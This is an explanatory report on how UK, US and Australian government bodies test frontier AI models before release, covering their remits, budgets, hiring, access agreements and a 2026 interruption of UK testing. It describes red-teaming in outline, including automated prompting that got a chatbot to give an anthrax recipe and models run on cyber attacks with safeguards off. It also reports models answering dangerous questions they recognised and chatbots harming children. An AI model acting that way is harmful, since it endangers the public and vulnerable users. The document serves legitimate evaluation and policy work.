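# How government evaluation bodies find AI model risks before release and work with developers to fix them

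## What government AI evaluation bodies are and where they act

A government AI evaluation body is a publicly funded organisation that tests AI models and advises government on the results, usually without the power to fine a company or block a release. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI) and a US centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. Most of its published evaluations carry its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it held from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026.

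These bodies mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They try to do this before the developer, the company or laboratory that trained the model, makes it public, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. In a capability evaluation, testers measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful output, such as training it to refuse or filtering its replies. In safeguard testing, or red-teaming, testers leave the safeguards on and try to get the harmful output anyway. Both kinds of test depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, because a hasty test may well miss things the model can do.

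### Regulators, developers and private testers

Ministers separated evaluation from regulation when they founded the UK body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is "not a regulator", will not designate any system as safe, and will not be responsible for release decisions. Unlike a regulator, which can issue orders and penalties, UK AISI reports what it finds. Ministers have so far relied on urging developers not to release unsafe systems. In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told them, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

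Australia may soon have an AI safety regulator alongside its existing AISI. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported the plan, which followed an AI agent's access to a Medicare data portal. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government expects to legislate in early 2027. The law would require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations of models, with civil penalties that the government has yet to specify. The AISI has no such powers.

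A developer's own safety team can see more than any outsider, including training data and unfinished versions of a model, but it works for the company whose launch its findings might delay. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where nobody outside could verify the results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. But CAISI's evaluations took place under voluntary agreements,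 so they still depended on the developers' consent.

Private evaluators are firms and non-profits that build and run tests, sometimes for developers or governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how one of them, Scale AI, divided the work with the US centre. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale produced DualChem, a set of 600 expert-curated questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and ran about 30 frontier models on it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that analysing the results and making policy from them had to remain the government's job.

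The DualChem results also show why testers need to evaluate both capability and safeguards. Models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%, but these scores don't measure safeguards. When models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it in most cases.

### The life of a model

How useful a finding is depends on when it arrives, as two kinds of harm to children illustrate. One is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated images. The other is harmful conversation, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm or drawing the child into sexual talk.

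Development starts with gathering text and images, much of it from the web, and deciding what to throw out. If the collection contains abuse images, an image model can learn to produce more of them. It may also learn to combine lawful photographs of children with adult pornography, so removing illegal files is not enough. The developer can filter the data at this stage, before building anything on it, though filtering takes computing time and removes some useful data by mistake.

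Training then turns the data into parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output, over weeks or months on expensive chips. Developers can test versions saved along the way and may discover an ability they did not want. More training can suppress the ability, but this is weaker than removing it. The surest way to remove something a model learned from bad data is to clean the data and train again, which for a frontier model means repeating one of the most expensive steps of the project.

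The developer then adds safeguards in the form of refusal training and filters that check what users type and what the model returns. Testers find faults in these safeguards by getting past them. The fix may be small, such as adding examples to the refusal training or retuning a filter. Another round of tests then checks that the model still answers legitimate questions, such as a teacher's question about how to recognise abuse. Most pre-deployment evaluation happens at this stage, when the model is nearly complete and close to launch. A government body's findings are therefore likely to change the current model's safeguards and, at best, the next model's training data.

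After release, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can still change it for every user at once. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and alter them, including by removing the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI then assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. After such a release, evaluators can warn people about the model but cannot fix the copies already in circulation.

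Open models also limit what a fix to a closed model achieves. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The lag may differ for image generation, but these figures suggest that a safeguard on a closed model may keep an ability out of general reach for months rather than years.

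The last stage is use in products. Other companies build tutoring apps and companion chatbots on the model, each with its own instructions and audience. Harmful conversations with children often appear only at this stage, because they depend on the user's age, weeks of earlier chat and the character the app gives the chatbot, all of which a short test leaves out. Each product may need its own fix, and some children will have encountered the problem before anyone reports it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected from the start that evaluators of psychological and other social effects would do part of their work after release, using usage data and incident reports.

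"Upstream" refers to design, data, training and safeguards, the stages before products and users depend on a model. People often defend upstream work on the ground that early fixes are cheaper. This argument rests on how models are built, since developers rarely publish what a given fix cost them. More precisely, the cost depends on how far the stage where somebody noticed a fault is from the stage where it arose. A gap in a filter is cheap to close even after launch, provided the developer still controls the model. Bad training data is expensive to fix if nobody notices it until just before launch, even though the model is not yet public.

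### How the bodies came about, and what their remits cover

The UK body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. Its functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's first list of evaluation priorities covered weapons, cybercrime, weak safeguards, loss of human control and "societal impacts", which included psychological effects, manipulation and discrimination.

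On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would share a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office, whose work would include studying the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that other parts of the department dealt with bias and discrimination.

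That account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list, which names biased outputs and discrimination. The daily work may have changed little, but the published remit became narrower. It now explicitly covers child abuse imagery, while the 2025 announcements neither include nor exclude children's harmful conversations with chatbots. Those conversations could still fall within the remit, since the AI Security Institute's listed research areas include how AI systems could influence people and reduce their autonomy.

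In July 2026, a new Prime Minister's office reorganised Whitehall. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took charge of online safety. Different departments now oversee model testing and policy on children's online safety.

The US centre started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). FedScoop judged the centre's primary role more or less unchanged. It is now called CAISSI,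 following the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Some experts told Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, that this use of the term was more aspirational than accurate.

According to NIST, CAISI's remit centres on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also covers the security of foreign models and the state of international competition. It does not mention abuse imagery or chatbot harm to children.

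Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026 to work alongside existing regulators, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its stated goals are to test new models and applications, support regulators, and shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. It also intends to monitor how AI affects families and communities, and it lists online safety among the areas of law it helps regulators apply. Harmful conversations with chatbots fit more clearly within this remit than within the other two.

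The three bodies also work through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run joint tests, for example on how models behave in different languages and whether AI agents leak data.

### Whether the state should do this work

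One argument for a state evaluator is accountability. Companies test to no common standard, and a public body answers to ministers and through them to voters. A second argument, made by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This is persuasive for weapons, and NIST says its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. It is less persuasive for the risks chatbots pose to children, where clinicians, teachers and child protection charities have the relevant knowledge.

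Governments also have no product to sell. This freedom from commercial pressure is valuable, but it does not make their evaluators neutral about the industry, because governments have other interests. The UK announced a partnership with the developer Anthropic to help the economy grow on the same day it gave its institute a security mission. CAISI's remit includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

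Some testing also needs legal permission that only the state can give. Making CSAM is a crime even for a well-meaning tester, so the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes a technology testing defence, which protects authorised testers who check whether AI tools can produce illegal sexual material. The state could authorise a company or a charity, though, so this is a stronger reason for the state to authorise testers than to run its own laboratory. Permission to test also does not guarantee access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

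Government testing can duplicate other work, since a developer's models may already be tested by its own team, a hired evaluator and two or three governments. In August 2026 the White House added voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how results would be reported, so it was unclear how the tests would fit with CAISI's existing cyber work. Shared tools reduce the duplication, and several national institutes, including the American one, use UK AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect. Some repetition is also useful, because a second team may break a safeguard that the first could not.

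The objection that oversight delays releases is weaker against an evaluation body than against a regulator, because the developer decides whether to wait for the evaluation results. But one government can delay another's evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite reports that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI's access resumed after 17 days.

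The objection with the most evidence is that these bodies are subject to political direction. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US centre, CAISSI, got a new director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the President could bring it prominence and money. The report's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too strong, because NIST lists an item on a Z.ai model released in mid-August and a draft guide under the CAISSI name that is open for comment until February 2027.

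Ministers can easily redirect these bodies. Kyle and Lutnick each changed the name and stated focus of one body by announcement. An amendment from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would write the American centre and its activities into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

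## Hiring, paying for and keeping the expertise

Testing a frontier model takes people from several professions. Machine learning engineers write the tests, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and adjust the set-up until the model performs as well as it can. Subject specialists then judge the output. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, describes UK AISI staff using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. It takes a microbiologist to tell whether the recipe would work. Another of the institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and building a realistic version takes someone who knows how such attacks unfold.

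Behavioural scientists measure how AI affects people. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials, UK AISI measures whether novices or students get better at potentially harmful tasks with help from AI. Child-protection specialists know how offenders approach children and what a distressed child is likely to type. Some staff also need security clearance, because tests for weapons risks can draw on classified information.

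The US centre covers less of this range. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, which work on agent security, AI in real-world use, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. None specialises in child protection.

Many of these specialists could earn more elsewhere, and for machine learning engineers the difference is very large. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The New York Times. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a research scientist post in December 2025 at $120,579 to $195,200. Both maximums are far below the multimillion-dollar packages that many UK AISI staff gave up. Some describe the job as a government "tour of duty". That sense of mission helps the institute recruit, but the phrase also implies that staff will eventually leave.

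### Money, staff and computing power

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report for the year to March 2026 from DSIT (2026), the science and technology department it then belonged to. In May 2024 its technical team had just over 30 researchers. The New York Times put the institute's staff at roughly 100, but the total is probably higher because it also includes managers and policy staff.

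The New York Times reported that the institute has £360 million of government backing, but did not say over how many years. ABC News reported that the US centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the UK body's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million, or £60 million, a year. At that rate, £360 million would last six years. Paying 100 people the £145,000 maximum would use only about a quarter of a £60 million budget, so much of the money probably goes on other things, such as computing, grants and contractors.

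Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would pay for about 50 people at the top of NIST's advertised salary range if the centre spent it on nothing else. The bill to write the centre into law, which the House Science Committee backed unanimously in June, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The White House's science director has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

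The reported figure for the Australian AISI is A$29.9 million, but it is less certain than the other two figures. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton gave neither a budget nor a headcount for the institute in his mid-2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*. If the A$29.9 million covers four years, it comes to just under A$7.5 million a year.

Computing power is harder to compare. Britain has publicly funded supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, but it is unclear how much of that capacity UK AISI uses. The amount affects test results, because a model often solves harder tasks when testers let it work for longer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". UK AISI has since released optstop, a tool that ends a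 test once the estimate is precise enough. Such tools save money, but they are unlikely to make up for an eightfold difference in funding. A body with little money has to run fewer or shorter tests, or rely on computing that somebody else provides.

### Hiring rules

British law normally requires civil service appointments to be on merit after fair and open competition. This is slower than hiring at AI companies, which normally take a week from application to a new recruit's arrival, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Peter Wallich, a former UK AISI manager, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to identify people with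 rare technical skills. In such a small field, a candidate's reputation and published work may be the best evidence of ability, and name-blind recruitment hides some of it.

The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, responded with a pilot of Class Approvals. It approves a category of post in advance and sets conditions on the type of role and how the institute must assess candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then hire within those limits without a separate open competition. It reports its appointments to the Commission, which expanded the pilot as the reporting improved. These approvals are rare. The Civil Service Commission (2025) publishes data on the appointees every six months, omitting names that departments have redacted for confidentiality. UK AISI also has its own recruitment team, which seeks out researchers and engineers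 at frontier AI companies, according to an AISI job advertisement.

The exceptions help more with hiring people than with keeping them. They exist to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, and a letter to departments from Gisela Stuart (2024), the First Civil Service Commissioner, refers to initial approvals of up to two years. To stay longer, someone hired this way may need another approval or may have to compete for the job.

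The US centre has used a similar shortcut, direct-hire authority, for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under this authority, NIST does not rank applicants or give veterans preference. One vacancy, for a research scientist, offered an appointment that NIST could extend up to four years without further competition. The appointment might also include a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless officials certified in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". An engineer with a secure job at a laboratory could reasonably see that as a risk. Applicants were also asked for a record of peer-reviewed research, which may exclude good engineers who have spent their careers on unpublished company work.

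CAISI employs only US citizens. UK AISI tells applicants that it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality, so it can recruit from a much larger pool, but some of its work requires security clearance. Wallich said that slow and restrictive vetting can prevent experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. The institute could therefore employ the right specialist and still be unable to include them in a discussion of a classified threat.

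For now, the American rules matter less than the lack of vacancies. In March, the centre was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). By 30 September its careers page listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time", without giving a reason, though one team still took part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies. The bill in Congress would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too.

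Charlton named some of the Australian institute's recruits but did not describe any special hiring rules. Kate Conroy leads the institute, and Professor Paul Salmon heads its safety science research. Other staff have worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind.

### Building expertise or buying it in

A body that cannot hire enough specialists can work with outside ones. The Australian AISI does this in both research projects that Charlton described. The AISI and the Gradient Institute, an independent non-profit, are studying what happens when many AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, interact. For example, a malicious instruction to one agent may spread through a whole network without any single company noticing. The two institutes are writing a framework to help researchers and policymakers understand such risks. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, leads the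 other project with support from the AISI and British partners. That project examines how people can oversee and check capable AI systems at scale.

Outside partners let a new body start testing models quickly. Charlton said the Australian AISI was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, whereas UK AISI spent thousands of hours in its first year building its own tests.

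When the Gradient project ends, the government will have the framework and whatever its own staff learned by helping to write it, but Gradient's researchers will take their skills to other work. If agents change and the framework needs revising, the AISI may have to go back to Gradient. The CSIRO project carries less of this risk because CSIRO is a public agency, so the knowledge will stay in government, though outside the institute. When an in-house expert leaves, an evaluation body usually keeps the test code, the results and colleagues who know how the work was done, but a team with only one biologist may lose the ability to run biology tests at all.

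A government can repeat a commissioned test on next year's models without the contractor only if its contract gives it the code, questions and raw results, rather than just a report. Either way, it needs some experts of its own to decide what to order, as the US centre did with Scale AI's DualChem test, and to notice when the work is poor.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something between the two in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research centre, run by a contractor, to supplement CAISI. Such centres work for government over long periods but employ people outside the civil service, so they have more freedom over pay. This could solve the hiring problem, but the laboratory would need far more money than CAISI has.

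UK AISI does its own research and also lists more than £15 million in grants to others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for example by making AISI a research funder. Assessing grant applications does take experts away from testing models, but grants also reach people who would never join the civil service.

Child protection is an area where outside experts are especially useful. Specialists keep their knowledge current by working in charities, clinics and the police, and they would gradually lose touch with current cases if they became full-time testers. In December 2025 UK AISI described working with other parts of government and outside experts on AI-generated abuse material. The institute still needs someone on staff who can turn their advice into a test.

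### Keeping knowledge when people leave

Much of what UK AISI has learned is now in software. It released its testing program, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. A test written in Inspect specifies the tasks, how the model attempts them (including any tools it may use), and how the results are scored. Inspect also logs each run. When the author of a test leaves, a colleague can run it on a new model and compare the scores. Some leading developers and other national institutes also use Inspect, so a new recruit may already know it.

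The institute has since added to it, publishing dozens of ready-made tests in 2024 and, in 2025, a toolkit for running AI agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Inspect Scout and Transect help staff interpret the long transcripts that agents produce. The institute also published a protocol for elicitation experiments and later, in June 2026, an *Engineering Playbook* with parts of the research software behind its evaluations. Written guidance like this helps different teams get comparable scores from the same model.

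A newcomer can also use stored results to see how quickly an ability has grown, provided the older tests are still hard enough to separate one model from another. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. Some results are too sensitive to publish, so only people with permission can read them.

Software and records preserve procedures better than they preserve judgement. An experienced tester can often tell when a low score comes from a faulty set-up rather than a weak model, a skill people mostly learn by working together. Secondments help pass it on. DSIT brings in outside specialists through an Expert Exchange Programme, and the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to allow transfers of experts. Wallich and a colleague also developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, spreading some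 understanding beyond the institute.

### Turnover at the US centre

The American centre has changed leaders repeatedly. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025. Soon afterwards, amid fears of layoffs, Fortune (2025) reported that neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head. Collin Burns was director for only days in April 2026. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

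The centre may lose more of its senior people to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three might do much the same work, but they would be further from the staff who run the tests. ABC News reported other departures without saying how many, so it is hard to tell how much technical skill the centre has lost. All six teams are closed to new applicants, so the centre would struggle to replace anyone who leaves.

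### Movement between laboratories and government

People who have built frontier models know where safeguards tend to fail and how to get the best performance out of a model. UK AISI employs former staff of OpenAI and Google for this reason. But they may own shares in a company whose models they test, have friends there, or hope to return.

Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Keeping the stake would have created an enormous conflict of interest, but few recruits would give up gains on that scale.

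The US vacancy required a confidential financial disclosure form within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Officials can use these forms to spot conflicts of interest, but the public cannot check them. Removing Burns was a much blunter measure, since the reported reason was a past employer rather than a shareholding or a biased decision. A stricter rule may be justified for a director, who could influence what the centre publishes about every company. Excluding engineers because of a past employer would rule out many of the people who know frontier models best. A milder rule would keep recruits off tests of a former employer's models, but there are so few leading developers that this could exclude them from much of the work.

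Disclosing or selling shares does little to address the conflict of interest created by the hope of a future job. Evaluators who expect to return to industry have a reason to avoid offending companies that might hire them, and with appointments of two to four years, they will soon be choosing their next job.

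## Getting access to a model before release

Before release, only the developer has the model, and the developer usually decides whether outsiders may use it and in what form. Evaluators can answer different questions with each form of access.

| What the developer provides | What testers can find out |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use with all safeguards on, through the public app or an API (a connection that lets a program send prompts in bulk) | How the model treats a member of the public, and whether a determined user can get past the safeguards |
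| The same model with the filters off | How much protection comes from the model's own refusals and how much from the filters around it |
| A "helpful-only" version, with no filters and no refusal training | What the model could do for someone who had defeated or removed its safeguards |
| The model's internal reasoning | Whether the model failed at a task or declined to try, and whether it recognised the test |
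| Versions saved during training | When an ability appeared, and whether there is still time to change the model |
| Developer documents, such as data records and internal test results | What went into the model, what the developer already knows, and whether its case for release holds up |
| The parameters | How easily further training removes the safeguards, and what is happening inside the model |

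Testers learn most by comparing results with and without safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should report both results and that governments should have access to models without safeguards. They found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had highly dangerous capabilities and also complied readily with harmful requests, and that either kind of test alone would have missed one of these problems.

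Deeper access lets testers measure capabilities that a model's safeguards can hide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated network attack with their cyber safeguards disabled. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The institute cautioned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. With only the public versions, testers might have recorded repeated refusals and learned little about what someone who stole the models could do with them.

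Access to a model's parameters reveals the most to testers and is the most dangerous kind of access to grant. Testers who hold a copy of the model can retrain it, examine its inner workings and keep their questions secret from the developer. But every copy is another target for theft. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports a warning from Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, that even the leading laboratories could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A government that asks for a copy therefore has to show that it can protect the model at least as well as the developer does.

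Evaluators can test an open-weight model without permission after its release, but before then they depend on the developer for access, as with any other model. Early access is especially valuable for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them.

When testing for harm to children, the deepest access to a model is not always the most useful. To learn whether an image model was trained on abuse images, testers need the developer's records of what it collected and filtered. They also need legal authorisation before trying to generate such images. Whether conversations become harmful depends on the finished product, so testers mostly need ordinary accounts, including some that the app treats as a child's, and enough time for realistic conversations.

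The outside testing of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 shows how much access a developer may give. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the deepest access any outside evaluator got was to a helpful-only or base version through an API, so none of them held the parameters. Outside assessors also received early versions of the model. CAISI and UK AISI both tested its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. Microsoft's red team, rather than a government body, tested for "psychosocial harms", the category closest to a chatbot's effect on a distressed child.

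### How a voluntary agreement works

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer lets an evaluation body test a model it has no legal duty to share. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee expressed "major concern" that UK AISI could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Access improved over the next two years. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

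The American centre, CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not name the earlier partners, but the centre had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the three companies' agreements as the renegotiated ones, whereas NIST describes them as new.

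The American agreements cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can check a model's answers against secret knowledge of weapons without sharing it with the developer. NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations suggests that access was routine, but the total may include assessments after release, which NIST did not count separately.

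How long testers have the model matters as much as which version they get. For GPT-5, the longest any outside evaluator had continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. In that time, a team has to connect the model to its tests, draw out the model's full ability, check surprising results and tell the developer, which then needs time to respond. If testers find a fault on the last day, it may reach the public even if it is easy to fix. NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing period, no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for withdrawing.

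The developer normally hears the results before the public does. At UK AISI, testers tell the developer about the problems they find, and the developer reports back on its attempts to fix them. In the United States, evaluators from across government may also take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies who work on AI and national security.

The public often cannot find out whether a test took place. When an MP asked which companies had given UK AISI their latest models before release, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. Companies can also decline to say. Fortune (2025) reported that Google would not answer direct questions about whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to British or American government evaluators. Google had joined an unenforceable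 pledge to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models.

Some secrecy is justified because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers and launch plans are commercially sensitive. Neither reason justifies hiding the fact that a test took place once the model is on sale. Without that information, customers cannot tell whether government testers have examined the model.

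In return, the developer gets skilled testing, sometimes informed by knowledge it could not buy. The New York Times reported that the British testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. Companies "actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies, a computer scientist and one of the testers, told the newspaper. The developer may also get an early warning of official concerns and a closer relationship with government. These benefits help explain why developers cooperate voluntarily. Because a company that feels badly treated can refuse next time, an evaluation body also has a reason to keep its partners happy.

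Some agreements focus more on research than on testing a particular release. In December 2025, Google DeepMind signed a memorandum with UK AISI on "foundational security and safety research" (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). Joint research can help testers better understand a company's systems, but it does not by itself entitle them to see the next model before launch.

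### The interruption of autumn 2026

The UK's access depended on the US government as well as on the developers. In June 2026, the US temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. One member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The US lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

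On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without first giving UK AISI access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had access. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied publicly that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before.

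Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

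If so, the policy would explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 before the request became public. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to certain US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access. The early British test of GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain, unless American officials had already finished with that model or were applying the policy less strictly than the official implied.

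Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, though it declined to comment to Politico. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear whether it withheld Sol and Luna. All three September models were already on sale when the story was published, so it was too late to test them before release.

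The White House then reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher, summarising the same report, writes that the decision restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A day later, Narayan announced that UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026).

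The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the newspaper reports of 24 September and 11 October. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least 40 days, counting from its release. The Gemini test is also weak evidence that access had returned to normal, because the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence in OpenAI's case. The tests were run with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so OpenAI must have cooperated, whether or not the tests took place before release.

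Journalists also differ on how forceful the White House was. Politico wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies, while Butcher wrote that it ordered them and Muncaster that it blocked access. After June, the difference may have mattered little in practice, because a company that had recently faced export restrictions at very short notice had good reason to treat a request as an order.

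It is reasonable to let American agencies test first when a model is very good at finding software flaws, because it could reveal weaknesses in American networks that officials would want to repair before more people had the model. But this justifies a short head start for the most capable cyber models better than a rule for every frontier model. When two governments test in turn, the second may have little time left before launch. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI, whose testing Washington was delaying, has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

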